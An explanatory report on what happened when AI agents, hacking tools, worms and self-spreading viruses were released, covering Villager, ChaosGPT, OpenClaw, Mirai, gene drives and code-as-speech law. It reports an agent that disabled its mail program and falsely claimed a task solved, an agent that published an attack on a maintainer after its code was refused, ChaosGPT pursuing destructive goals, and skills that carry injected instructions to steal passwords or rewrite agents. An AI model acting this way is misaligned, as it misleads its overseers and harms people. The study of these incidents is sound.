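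Villager connects a collection of hacking tools to models from DeepSeek. A Chinese group called Cyberspike put it on PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software, in July 2025. Straiker, which sells security for AI systems, warned in September that Villager could become a successor to Cobalt Strike. Straiker reported that people had downloaded Villager about 10,000 times in two months and that an earlier Cyberspike product had contained known malware.

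The download count is a poor measure of how many people used Villager, because automated services copy new packages from PyPI, security researchers download suspicious ones, and one person may download the same package many times. Researchers had found thousands of criminals' Cobalt Strike servers, but Straiker did not report a confirmed attack with Villager, so its comparison of the two tools was a prediction.

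Attacks by agents may be harder to count in the same way. A scaffold such as HexStrike AI mostly runs familiar programs, so a victim may see only those programs' traffic and have no reason to suspect an agent. Investigators can sometimes recognise published agents, as in the attack on Taiwan's government that Dream reported in August 2026, but it is unknown how often they fail to.

### What the tools and the agent each contributed

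In the 2025 campaign, the agent ran tools for attacks that skilled people had been able to carry out for years, read the output and decided what to try next. This probably let a small number of people work on many more targets at once, but nobody has compared the group's results with what it could have done by hand. A well-funded group could also have hired more hackers. The agent might have given a less capable group skills it lacked as well as saving it labour, but users would still have needed to recognise results the agent had invented, which would have limited how much a beginner gained.

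The agent would have been less useful without the tools, since it would have had to write its own. Agents can now also use every open-source toolkit that programmers published for people, which those programmers could hardly have considered at the time. Withdrawing the toolkits now would achieve little because copies are widespread, and penetration testers depend on them.

The campaign is also a limited example of an agent acting without further human decisions, because people still chose each target and approved the serious steps. The agent's autonomy mattered mainly because it reduced the work people had to do between those decisions.

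Keeping the agents in Happe and Cito's audit private would not have prevented the campaign, because the hackers wrote their own scaffold. It remains unclear, even after the warnings about HexStrike AI and Villager, how much a published scaffold helps people who can't write their own. Researchers could test this by having people of similar skill attack systems built for the experiment, using the same model and tools, and giving only some of them a published scaffold.

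The model was the only part of the hackers' system that another party could switch off. Happe and Cito therefore treat model developers, who can refuse requests and close accounts, as an important defence against published agents. But they warn defenders not to assume that an attacker's model will refuse anything. A developer also cannot stop someone who runs an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 privately.

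## What happened when general-purpose agents were published?

Unlike HexStrike AI and Villager, which do one kind of work, a general-purpose agent takes on whatever job its user gives it. Programmers have published such agents since 2023, so there is some evidence of how people use them.

### Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT

Auto-GPT was the first general-purpose agent to become famous. Toran Bruce Richards, a video-game developer, put it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It was a scaffold with no model of its own, so users paid OpenAI to use its models. The user entered up to five goals, and the program then ran the agent loop, searching the web, saving notes and writing files. It asked for approval before each step unless the user turned on continuous mode.

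Within about a week, an anonymous user turned that setting on, named the agent ChaosGPT, and gave it five goals that included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. A video of the run shows the agent searching for the most destructive weapons and saving a note about the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. ChaosGPT tried to get a second agent, which ran on the older GPT-3.5, to help with the research, but the second agent refused. ChaosGPT also posted threats on Twitter, which later suspended its account.

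ChaosGPT achieved little, mainly because GPT-4 couldn't carry out a long plan. Users of Auto-GPT often complained that it got stuck in loops and ran up bills on simple jobs. ChaosGPT could do little besides search, write and post, and OpenAI could have closed the user's account at any time. The user may also have been joking. A failure with a 2023 model is poor evidence that published agents are safe now. But ChaosGPT showed that when many people download an agent, one of them will soon give it the worst goal they can think of.

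### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published an open-source personal assistant in November 2025 and renamed it several times before settling on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. He now works for OpenAI and maintains the project with the OpenClaw Foundation.

People give OpenClaw instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Each message goes to the gateway, a program on the user's computer. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), the gateway sends the message to a model along with the chat history, any add-ons and the list of permitted tools. The agent can then run commands and programs on the computer. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a user asking it to turn the week's conversations into a to-do list. It can do such jobs only if the user lets it read messages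 and files, and many users also give it passwords for other services.

OpenClaw also runs when nobody has asked for anything. One user found that it was waking 48 times a day to check for scheduled tasks, and that each check cost money. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes this complaint and reports that OpenClaw had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub by August 2026. A star is a kind of bookmark, so the figure measures interest. Nobody seems to know how many people run the software, so we can't say what proportion of them it has helped or harmed.

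### What users say they gained

Ma and colleagues have the largest body of evidence on benefits, drawn from 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments collected from the end of January to late April 2026. They used a language model to help pick out 73,093 whose writers described using OpenClaw and mentioned something that mattered to them, such as saving money or keeping control. The writer was satisfied on that point in 55 per cent of these. The table covers the posts that also described particular results.

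| Result the post described | Posts | Share in which the writer was satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76% |
| Whether the agent did the job | 18,646 | 68% |
| Cost | 6,955 | 35% |
| Work of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29% |
| Risk | 1,026 | 11% |

Users who described a gain often said that an agent had saved them time, and less often that it had produced a better result. One said an agent had built applications that would otherwise have cost 20 to 200 dollars a month.

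These posts are weak evidence of benefit because nobody timed the work or checked its quality. One enthusiast may have written many of them, and people who gave up early probably wrote few. They are also weak evidence of harm because people who post about cost or risk usually have a complaint, so the low figures don't mean that most users overspent or got hurt. The posts about risk mostly described access that users had granted the agent, and few described damage.

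### Flaws and malicious add-ons

Some of OpenClaw's problems came from what its maintainers published. Researchers filed 470 security advisories (notices of flaws) between 31 January and 15 April 2026, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). The first 73 came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 arrived in less than two weeks, while the developers were still fixing the flaws from the first group.

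The number of flaws is high for a program that holds people's passwords. But the code was public, so outsiders could look for them, and this old argument for open source held up fairly well. Getting the fixes onto people's machines was harder. *ASTELD* (2026), a study of how to classify agents, cites reports from late March that attackers could use known flaws to take over more than 15,000 installations.

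Add-ons caused a different problem. OpenClaw's users can install skills, which are folders of instructions that sometimes include small programs. The agent follows these instructions with all the access it has. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) explains that an attacker can therefore hide a malicious program in a skill, or write a plain-English instruction telling the agent to send a password somewhere.

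Anyone with a text file and an account more than a week old could upload a skill to ClawHub, the main site for sharing them. By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, 677 of them to just one, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The malicious skills had names similar to those of popular skills and installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency.

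Other counts are lower. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, and later raised its total to 824. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 by hand, but its researchers didn't have time to check every skill their software had flagged. The totals differ partly because attackers upload the same skill many times under different names. None of the totals shows how many people lost anything, and download figures are an unreliable guide because the attackers inflated them.

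The maintainers could have required more of people who uploaded skills, so this harm came largely from how they published the software. Criminals have long uploaded malicious packages to sites such as PyPI, so the problem isn't unique to agents. But a skill is harder to screen than a package because the dangerous part may be an ordinary-looking sentence.

### Careless launches

Other harms depended more on the people who ran OpenClaw. The gateway normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026). Some users put it on a rented server or changed its settings so they could reach it from elsewhere, which let strangers reach it too. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, describes a security researcher who found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages on the public internet. The researcher could read the passwords for connected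 services, and got full control of the isolated environment the agent ran in by typing requests into the chat window.

The counts of exposed OpenClaw installations come mostly from companies that sell security, and they disagree. Censys found 21,639 on 31 January. *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports that SecurityScorecard later found 40,214, but at only 28,663 internet addresses. For late March, *ASTELD* repeats a figure of more than 500,000, while *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports that Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March. These two figures probably measure different things, since one is about eight times the other. An exposed installation may also still require a password before a stranger can use its control page.

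There is even less evidence of how often criminals took advantage. Over about five weeks, the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which monitors attacks, recorded 52 requests to a honeypot that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI products. Somebody was looking for these products, but apparently with little effort.

The people who launched the exposed installations seem mostly to blame for them. But one Reddit user complained that OpenClaw's default settings had left the gateway open to everyone. If that was true of their version, the maintainers were partly to blame.

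An agent with broad access can also do damage when no criminal is involved. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Sap and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks working with agents that had email accounts and control of their own machines, and some tried to trick them. When asked to delete a confidential email, one agent disabled its own mail program and reported that it had solved the problem (The Decoder, *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*). In another test, OpenClaw's safety rate was 58.9 per cent overall and zero when the instructions were ambiguous (*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, 2026). The researchers in both studies were looking for failures, so the results don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

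### The matplotlib case

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a popular free software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun offered the project a small speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, turned it down because the maintainers had reserved that task for people, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The account replied with a link to an article on its own blog, as Willison (2026) noted in *12th February 2026*. The article, about 1,100 words long, accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and gatekeeping, and got some facts wrong. The agent later published an apology.

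It is less certain that nobody told the agent to write the article. Shambaugh reviewed the evidence in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his site, The Shamblog. The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the article appeared eight hours into that period, too soon for a person to have researched and written it by hand. He estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that its operator ordered or approved the article, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are the estimates of one man, who was also the target, but he lists the evidence for each possibility. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) is more cautious and says that the agent "allegedly" published the post.

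Six days after the article appeared, the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. They had set up an OpenClaw agent to find bugs in scientific software, submit fixes and write a blog about its work. When it told them about a comment, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither told the agent to write the article nor read it before it was published.

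The agent's character came from a text file that included the line "Don't stand down". The operator didn't know when that line had appeared. OpenClaw's standard version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, so the agent may have written the line itself. The file contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

Nobody had found the operator before this. Shambaugh had appealed for information on The Shamblog, and a reader had shown him how to analyse the account's activity, but this showed only when it was active, not who ran it. The operator had given the agent its own accounts and switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it did. Shambaugh later found a few clues to the operator's location, but he did not publish them and has not named anyone. He wants a way to trace agents to the people who run them.

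As a precaution, the operator ran the agent on an isolated machine, which protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh. Most of the fault lies with the operator, who launched the agent, told it not to ask for guidance, didn't read what it published, and left it running for days after the article appeared. The publishers contributed by supplying a character file that the agent could rewrite and by making the experiment easy enough to try on a whim.

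### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where agents post and people are only supposed to read. The operator said the matplotlib agent spent time there early on, so other agents' posts may have influenced its character file. This is only a guess, and Moltbook is poor evidence of how agents affect one another because many of the "agents" were people. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as agents produced 54 per cent of the activity, though it is unclear whether they wrote the posts or told agents what to write. Reporters also found a lot of human activity there, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

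There is better evidence that text from a stranger can change what an agent does. *MalSkillBench* describes moltbookagent, a skill on ClawHub with a script that rewrites the agent's instructions to describe a "sovereign" agent that expands and evolves. An agent could write and upload such a skill as easily as a person could.

### How open-source projects responded

Somebody has to read every contribution to an open-source project, and agents can produce contributions much faster than volunteers can read them, so many projects have adopted rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 281 policies on AI from popular projects and well-known organisations. Of these, 83 per cent allow or encourage code written with AI, while 15 per cent forbid it. But 67 per cent also require a lot of human involvement, such as reviewing the code, testing it and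 being able to explain it. Most of these rules are probably very new, since 84 of the 92 separate policy files whose history the researchers traced dated from 2026.

Several projects accept help from AI but refuse unsupervised agents. The maintainers of Requests, a Python library that fetches web pages, allow contributors to use language models but ban "unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw". The maintainers of Starship, a program for customising the command line, also forbid OpenClaw by name.

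Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden". Explicit bans alone don't support that conclusion, because at most 26 of the 281 policies (9 per cent) contain one. However, an agent whose operator never looks at the code would also break the more common rule that a person must understand the code.

Some of the projects that ban these agents also publish software that people use to build them. One is llama.cpp, which can run an agent's open-weight model on an ordinary computer. Its maintainers object to people launching agents at their project, but they continue to publish the software.

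The llama.cpp maintainers' rules include an instruction for OpenClaw agents to stop and remove the project from their list of targets. This works only if an agent obeys text from a stranger, the same behavior that makes malicious skills dangerous. Maintainers can close unwanted contributions and ban accounts, but an operator can open another account. Nobody has yet measured whether the rules reduce unwanted contributions or mainly discourage honest newcomers.

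### Research that nobody has fully checked

Scientists who use agents can have the same problem with their own results. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a subject, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make useful progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and had proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth.

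Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated that a full review would take months, and they released the work unedited, as it stood on 25 September 2026. They wanted other researchers to see what agents could already do and to try the same in their own fields. They also argued that universities and journals should start preparing at once, because institutions take years to change while models improve within months. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a computer had verified every step of some of the proofs. They did not claim that all of the work was correct or new.

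They acknowledge a serious objection to releasing work this way. Journals and readers assume that authors have checked their own papers, and later reviewers can't replace that first check. The release also leaves much of the checking to readers. A survey they cite found that 46 per cent of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

In a related complaint in September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration against AI companies' use of mathematical problems as benchmarks. They were not responding to this release. Gusev and Bernal Neira share the concern that hurried announcements can come before careful explanation and credit for earlier work, but they don't think using AI on famous problems is harmful in itself.

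The release burdens other people less than the matplotlib contribution did, because nobody has to read it and its authors are open about what they haven't checked. But researchers who haven't read all their results can't rule out that some are dangerous. That probably matters little in optimisation theory but would matter a great deal in virology. The H5N1 papers at least had authors and reviewers who knew what was in them.

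## What happened when people released things that spread by themselves?

The agents that people have published so far mostly stay where somebody installs them. Even if a user sets up OpenClaw carelessly, there won't be another copy until someone else downloads it. Some older releases spread by themselves. Programmers have launched worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, and landowners have released viruses that kill rabbits. Other people published the knowledge behind most of these worms and viruses, so we can compare the effects of publishing with the effects of releasing.

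### The Morris worm

In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm to show how poor security was on the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, describes how he designed it. He wanted the worm to spread widely but use too little of each computer's time to be noticed. Several copies would slow a computer down, so the worm checked for an existing copy before installing itself. But an administrator could have kept it out by making a computer falsely report that it already had one. Morris therefore made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven when a computer reported a copy.

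Robert Morris badly underestimated how often copies of his worm would reach the same machine. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, the Purdue computer scientist Eugene Spafford lists a computer at the University of Chicago that recorded more than 225 infection attempts in seven and a half hours. The worm was programmed so that one in seven copies would keep running even if the machine was already infected. If all of those attempts had found a copy already there, the rule would have added about 32 more, each looking for further machines to enter. Overloaded computers slowed to a halt or crashed.

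Morris launched the worm from a computer at MIT on the evening of 2 November. People at Stanford found it at nine o'clock, and before midnight it had reached Berkeley, Princeton and an army laboratory. Morris saw that it was spreading much faster than he had planned and telephoned a friend at Harvard, who at 3.34 a.m. anonymously posted instructions for stopping it. The worm had clogged the network so badly that the message took more than a day to get through. Morris had no other way to intervene, because he had not built in a way to stop the worm spreading.

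Newspapers reported that the worm had infected 6,000 computers. *Computer Security* (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), a US General Accounting Office report, traced this figure to an estimate that 10 per cent of MIT's machines had been infected, which somebody then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. Other researchers thought it could be below 1,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Legal Doubts Rise in Computer Virus Case*. The Harvard researcher estimated the cost at $100,000 to $10 million, mostly in lost staff and computer time. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told Hoy and colleagues that it could have with a few changes.

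A court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Cornell suspended him and later refused to take him back. He finished his doctorate at Harvard and became a professor at MIT. As of 2003, according to Spafford, Morris had never explained his motives outside the courtroom.

Morris could have published the flaws he had found. Some readers might then have used them to break into computers, but they would have had to write a program first, and administrators could have made repairs in the meantime. After the worm spread, people had to decide how much to publish about how it worked. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, asked Purdue to stop letting outsiders read its files on the worm. Purdue agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Purdue Agrees to Withhold Details of ‘Virus’ Program*, although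 Spafford thought trying to control the information was "a losing battle" because hundreds of copies were already out. He also understood that administrators wanted the code to check that they had closed every hole.

Spafford then described the worm's parts in detail in *The Internet Worm Project*. He left out nearly all the code because many machines were still vulnerable. Readers could learn how the worm worked without getting a working copy, and he could correct the description if he found a mistake. He also thought openness had helped defeat the worm, because programmers at many universities could take it apart and send one another fixes. Most sites were rid of it within two days.

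### Welchia, a worm that made repairs

Morris's worm did nothing useful for the people whose computers it entered. Fifteen years later, someone released a worm that was apparently meant to help the owners of the computers it infected.

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread among Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for the month before. InternetNews' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions* reported more than 572,000 infections. About a week after Blaster appeared, an unknown programmer released Welchia, a worm also called Nachi. *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) describes how Welchia entered computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster and tried to download Microsoft's patch. The security company Symantec rated Welchia's severity four out of five and warned that it made computers unstable.

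The traffic was a bigger problem than the instability. Every copy looked for more computers by sending messages to huge numbers of addresses, and the combined traffic swamped networks. Some administrators had to shut down parts of their networks. Welchia disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks, and for several hours in September it stopped the US State Department from checking visa applicants against its watch list.

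Nobody knows how much good Welchia did. Symantec saw Blaster infections fall by 15 to 20 per cent over two days, but many owners were installing the patch themselves at the time. The author never came forward and, as far as is publicly known, nobody has identified them, so they faced no consequences. Other people soon launched modified versions. Ullrich's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML*, published the following February, describes one with additional ways of getting into computers.

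Microsoft's patch and the free removal tools from security companies did much the same job as Welchia. They didn't swamp anyone's network, because each owner decided whether and when to use them, and a hospital could test the patch on a spare machine first. Welchia had the advantage of repairing computers whose owners would never have got round to it, but it took the decision away from everyone else. Its author could also have tested a single copy carefully and still missed the main danger, which came from many thousands of copies running at once.

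### Mirai, a worm whose author published it

Paras Jha, an American student, wrote a program called Mirai, launched it with two partners on 1 August 2016, and published it two months later. Mirai spread among home routers, security cameras and video recorders by trying factory passwords that their owners had never changed. Each infected device searched for others to infect and, on command, flooded a target with traffic until the target stopped responding. Security researchers call a collection of devices under one person's control a botnet.

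*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) measured Mirai's growth by watching 4.7 million internet addresses for traffic with its distinctive pattern. Mirai infected 11,000 devices in ten minutes and 64,500 in 20 hours, then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. Its operators, unlike Morris, could still direct their worm after releasing it, because the infected devices reported to a server they ran. In September they used it to attack the website of the journalist Brian Krebs with 35 times the traffic of an average attack on the site.

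On 30 September Jha posted the source code on a hacking forum under a false name. He hoped that other people's botnets would help hide his own, according to Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* (2016). Other people then launched their own. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 sets of control servers with no infrastructure in common, though they could not show that each had a different operator. In five months they recorded 15,194 attacks on about 5,000 victims. On 21 October a botnet separate from the original attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Amazon, Netflix and Twitter hard to reach.

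The effect of publication on the total number of infected devices is less clear. Softpedia wrote in mid-October that copycats had already more than doubled the original botnet. Antonakakis and colleagues measured a doubling only at the end of November, when a new version that broke into routers in a different way briefly raised the total to about 600,000. The total fell to around 100,000 by the end of February, partly because Deutsche Telekom quickly patched its customers' routers and apparently also because other network operators acted. Publication clearly produced more botnet operators, but they competed for many of the same devices, and their versions of Mirai removed one another.

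The copycats didn't need much skill. The botnet that attacked Dyn seems to have been the largest, judging by how often devices looked up its servers, but Antonakakis and colleagues saw no sign that its operator had improved the code. Another operator kept adding passwords, and that botnet ranked nineteenth out of 33. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's idea that ready-made code helps people who could not have written it.

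Publishing the code also helped defenders, because Antonakakis and colleagues used it to work out how to recognise Mirai's traffic. But it didn't reveal anything most owners could easily fix, since the weakness was a factory password on a camera that might have no convenient way to change it. *Tracking Mirai variants* (Liu and Wang, 2018) analysed more than 32,000 samples and attributed the spread of variants to the publication. Somebody would probably have written a similar worm without the published code, because one called BASHLITE was already guessing passwords on such devices, but it seems less likely that dozens of people would have done so within a few months.

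Krebs named Jha in January 2017. Jha and his partners pleaded guilty, helped the FBI with other cases, and received five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service each. Another court ordered Jha to pay $8.6 million for attacks on his university. Daniel Kaye, who used a version of Mirai against a Liberian telephone company, went to prison in Britain. The code stayed in circulation despite these penalties, and SecurityWeek later noted that the variants were still growing after the developer's apparent arrest.

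### Two viruses that kill rabbits

People had already learned in the 1950s how hard it is to contain something that multiplies. Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French doctor, wanted to get rid of the rabbits on his walled estate west of Paris. He knew that Australia had recently released myxoma virus, which had killed millions of rabbits there. Scientists had reported the results openly, but publishing them did not spread the virus. In June 1952 he got a sample of the virus from a laboratory in Switzerland and gave it to two rabbits.

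Nearly all the rabbits on the estate died within about six weeks. He had expected the wall to contain the disease, but by autumn it had appeared about 50 kilometres away. By the end of 1954 it had killed roughly 90 per cent of the wild rabbits in France and had spread through much of western Europe. In Britain some farmers carried sick rabbits to their own land, and Parliament made this an offence.

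Farmers and foresters were delighted, because rabbits eat crops and young trees, but hunters and rabbit breeders were unhappy. In Spain, the Iberian lynx and the imperial eagle lost much of their food. A French court fined Armand-Delille 5,000 francs in 1955, or about $14 at the time. The next year, a senior forestry official gave him a gold medal with his portrait on one side and a dead rabbit on the other.

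Farmers and local councils in New Zealand wanted to import rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, which Australian scientists had been testing on an island until it escaped to the mainland in 1995. Officials refused permission in July 1997 because they thought too little was known about how well the virus would work. Before the end of August it was killing rabbits in Central Otago. Somebody had smuggled it in, and farmers were spreading it from one property to another. In September the government gave up trying to contain the virus and legalised spreading it.

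Nobody seems to have been punished for bringing the virus in. It killed most of the rabbits in some places and far fewer in others. Farmers probably made it less effective by spreading it in bait, because some rabbits got a dose too weak to kill them and became immune. In 2018 the government released another strain, this time lawfully, to overcome the immunity that had built up.

The unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning groups acts for everyone, explains only part of these two cases. Armand-Delille and the New Zealand farmers stood to gain from dead rabbits, while other people suffered much of the harm. They might have gone ahead even if they had estimated the effects perfectly.

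Publishing the Australian experiment let anyone read about it, but almost no reader could start an outbreak, because that took a sample of the myxoma virus. Once Armand-Delille had released the virus, no later decision by him, officials or hunters made much difference. The virus also changed without human help. Milder strains spread better because the rabbits that carried them lived longer, and rabbits gradually became more resistant, so their numbers partly recovered.

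### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one of them at random to each offspring. If one copy is altered, about half of the offspring inherit the alteration. In a population of steady size, an animal has on average two offspring that survive to breed, and on average one of a carrier's two inherits the altered gene. The gene therefore stays rare unless it helps the animals that have it.

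A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself onto the matching chromosome in the cells that become eggs and sperm, so a carrier passes it to nearly all of its offspring instead of half. While carriers are rare, their number roughly doubles each generation.

Suppose the drive starts as 1 per cent of the copies of a gene in a wild population, the animals mate at random, and the drive always copies itself and does them no harm. An animal passes on a copy without the drive only if both of its copies lack it. If a share q of all copies lack the drive, the share in the next generation is q × q. That share goes from 0.99 to 0.98, then 0.96, and falls faster and faster.

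| Generation | Share with an ordinary altered gene | Share with a gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1% | 8% |
| 6 | 1% | 47% |
| 9 | 1% | 99% |

Nine generations take less than a year in many mosquitoes and several years in rats. A drive can spread even if it harms the animals that carry it. If carriers leave 30 per cent fewer offspring, each has 1.4 instead of two. Nearly all of those offspring inherit the drive, so the number of carriers still grows by about 40 per cent a generation at first. With an ordinary gene that did the same harm, the number would fall by 30 per cent a generation. This is why biologists hope to use drives to make mosquitoes infertile or unable to carry malaria. Real drives spread less well than the table shows, because copying sometimes fails and some animals are resistant.

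### Esvelt publishes before building

In 2013 Kevin Esvelt, then a biologist at Harvard, realised that the gene-editing method CRISPR would make gene drives much easier to build. He and his colleagues published the idea in the journal *eLife* in July 2014, before they had built one. They also described possible safeguards, including another drive that could overwrite an unwanted one. On the same day, in *Science*, they and several policy specialists called for public discussion and better regulation. Outsiders were in a much weaker position with the H5N1 and horsepox research, because scientists had made those viruses before the argument about them began.

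Keeping the idea secret would probably have gained little time, because other scientists were close behind. Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier in San Diego, apparently working independently, built the first such drive in an animal, the fruit fly, and published the result in March 2015. A few escaped flies might have been enough to spread it. That August, members of both groups joined other researchers in recommending that laboratories use more than one form of confinement. The 2014 paper may also have encouraged more laboratories to build drives, but this effect is hard to measure.

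Esvelt has defended disclosure partly by pointing to how gene drives work. They spread over generations, so people have months or years to respond. Anyone who sequences the animals' DNA can detect a drive, and another drive could in principle undo it. He has been much more reluctant to see scientists publish ways of making pandemic viruses, which spread in days and which nobody can overwrite. His reasons for disclosure would not apply to a computer worm either, since Morris's worm had spread across the United States before Morris could get a warning out.

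Esvelt later decided he had been wrong to suggest this kind of drive for conservation in his early work. In 2017 he and Neil Gemmell, a geneticist in New Zealand, warned that building a standard self-spreading drive was much like creating a new invasive species. Australian possums are a serious pest in New Zealand, but a drive that wiped them out there could spread to Australia, where they are native. A year later Esvelt and other researchers calculated that releasing a few animals could often spread a drive through a whole population and into neighbouring ones, even if some animals were resistant. Esvelt now favours drives designed to run out after a number of generations.

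Malaria is the hardest case for this position. It kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young children in Africa, and a drive that stopped at a border would leave people on the other side unprotected. Esvelt accepts that a self-spreading drive may be justified against malaria if the affected countries agree. Nobody is publicly known to have released a CRISPR gene drive into the wild.

### What carries over to agents

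Someone who downloads a toolkit chooses each victim, whereas Morris made one decision, to release his worm, and it then spread to thousands of computers that nobody had chosen. The worm had no users, so the usual defence of publishing tools, that users are responsible for what they do with them, doesn't cover those later infections. Publishing a worm's code leaves slightly more to human choice than releasing the worm does, because each of Mirai's copycats had to set up servers and start an outbreak, though none of them chose which cameras it infected.

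Today's published agents have some of the features that made these releases hard to control, but mostly lack the most important one.

| Feature | Example | Published agents today |
|---|---|---|
| It makes more copies of itself | All the worms, viruses and gene drives | Mostly no; a person installs each copy |
| Its victims supply what it needs to keep going | Worms ran on other people's computers | Mostly no; an operator pays for a model and a machine |
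| Nobody can recall it | Morris worm, myxoma virus | The publisher can't, but an operator can usually stop a copy |
| Many copies do harm that one would not | Welchia | Yes, as when agents send volunteers more code than they can read |
| Other people change it after release | Mirai | Yes, and often just by editing a text file |
| It finds ways in that its maker didn't foresee | None of the worms | Possible with the strongest models |

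The worms could keep running on other people's computers because they were small. Morris's worm began each infection with a 99-line program, and Mirai was small enough to run on a camera. An agent also needs a model, so it is harder to keep one running this way, though this will get easier as small models improve.

Worms could break into computers only by the methods they were written with, a limit that an agent might not share. Morris gave his worm four methods, and it died out once administrators had blocked them. It also ran on only two kinds of machine, which spared at least nine-tenths of the internet. An agent that could look for new flaws as the old ones were fixed would be harder to stop. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can already break out of one company's systems and into another's. There is no well-documented case of a published agent doing this, then installing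 itself on the new machine and carrying on from there.

Text can also spread between agents without any agent copying itself. In 2024 the researchers Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi wrote an email that made an AI assistant include the same text in its own messages, so that other assistants would read it and do the same. They named it Morris II and tested it only on assistants they had set up themselves. Assistants that read strangers' messages and answer them unsupervised are now common, and such a text could pass from one to the next without anyone deciding to send it on.

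## Does the law distinguish publishing code from running an agent?

Robert Morris argued on appeal that he never meant his worm to do damage. The court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant it to enter computers he had no right to use, which was all the intent the law required. Nobody prosecuted Eugene Spafford for publishing a detailed description of the same worm.

American law therefore distinguishes publishing code from running it, and protects publishing much more strongly. But judges developed the distinction for programs that somebody runs on purpose, and it is harder to apply when a program does something that neither its author nor its user chose.

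### Encryption code as speech

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the US State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials classed the program as a munition, so he needed a licence to publish it where foreigners might read it. He sued, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for him two to one in *Bernstein v. United States*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations, and that officials could not have open-ended power to forbid this in advance. The dissenting judge thought that source code is mainly a way to control a computer.

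The ruling isn't binding precedent, though people often cite it as having settled that code is speech. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules in 2000, and the case ended without a new decision. The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), and that ruling still stands.

Even when code is speech, a government can sometimes restrict it. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order forbidding a hacker magazine to post it. The judges reasoned that the law was aimed at what the program did, regardless of any ideas it expressed.

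The *Bernstein* majority also limited its reasoning to source code, which people can read, and excluded the machine-readable version that a computer runs. A scaffold is ordinary source code, often with instructions in plain English, so its publisher has a fairly good claim to protection. Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the usual sense, and no American appeal court seems to have decided whether publishing them is speech. If courts followed *Bernstein* closely, they would protect the scaffold more strongly than the weights, although most of an agent's ability usually comes from the weights.

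### Export rules and printable guns

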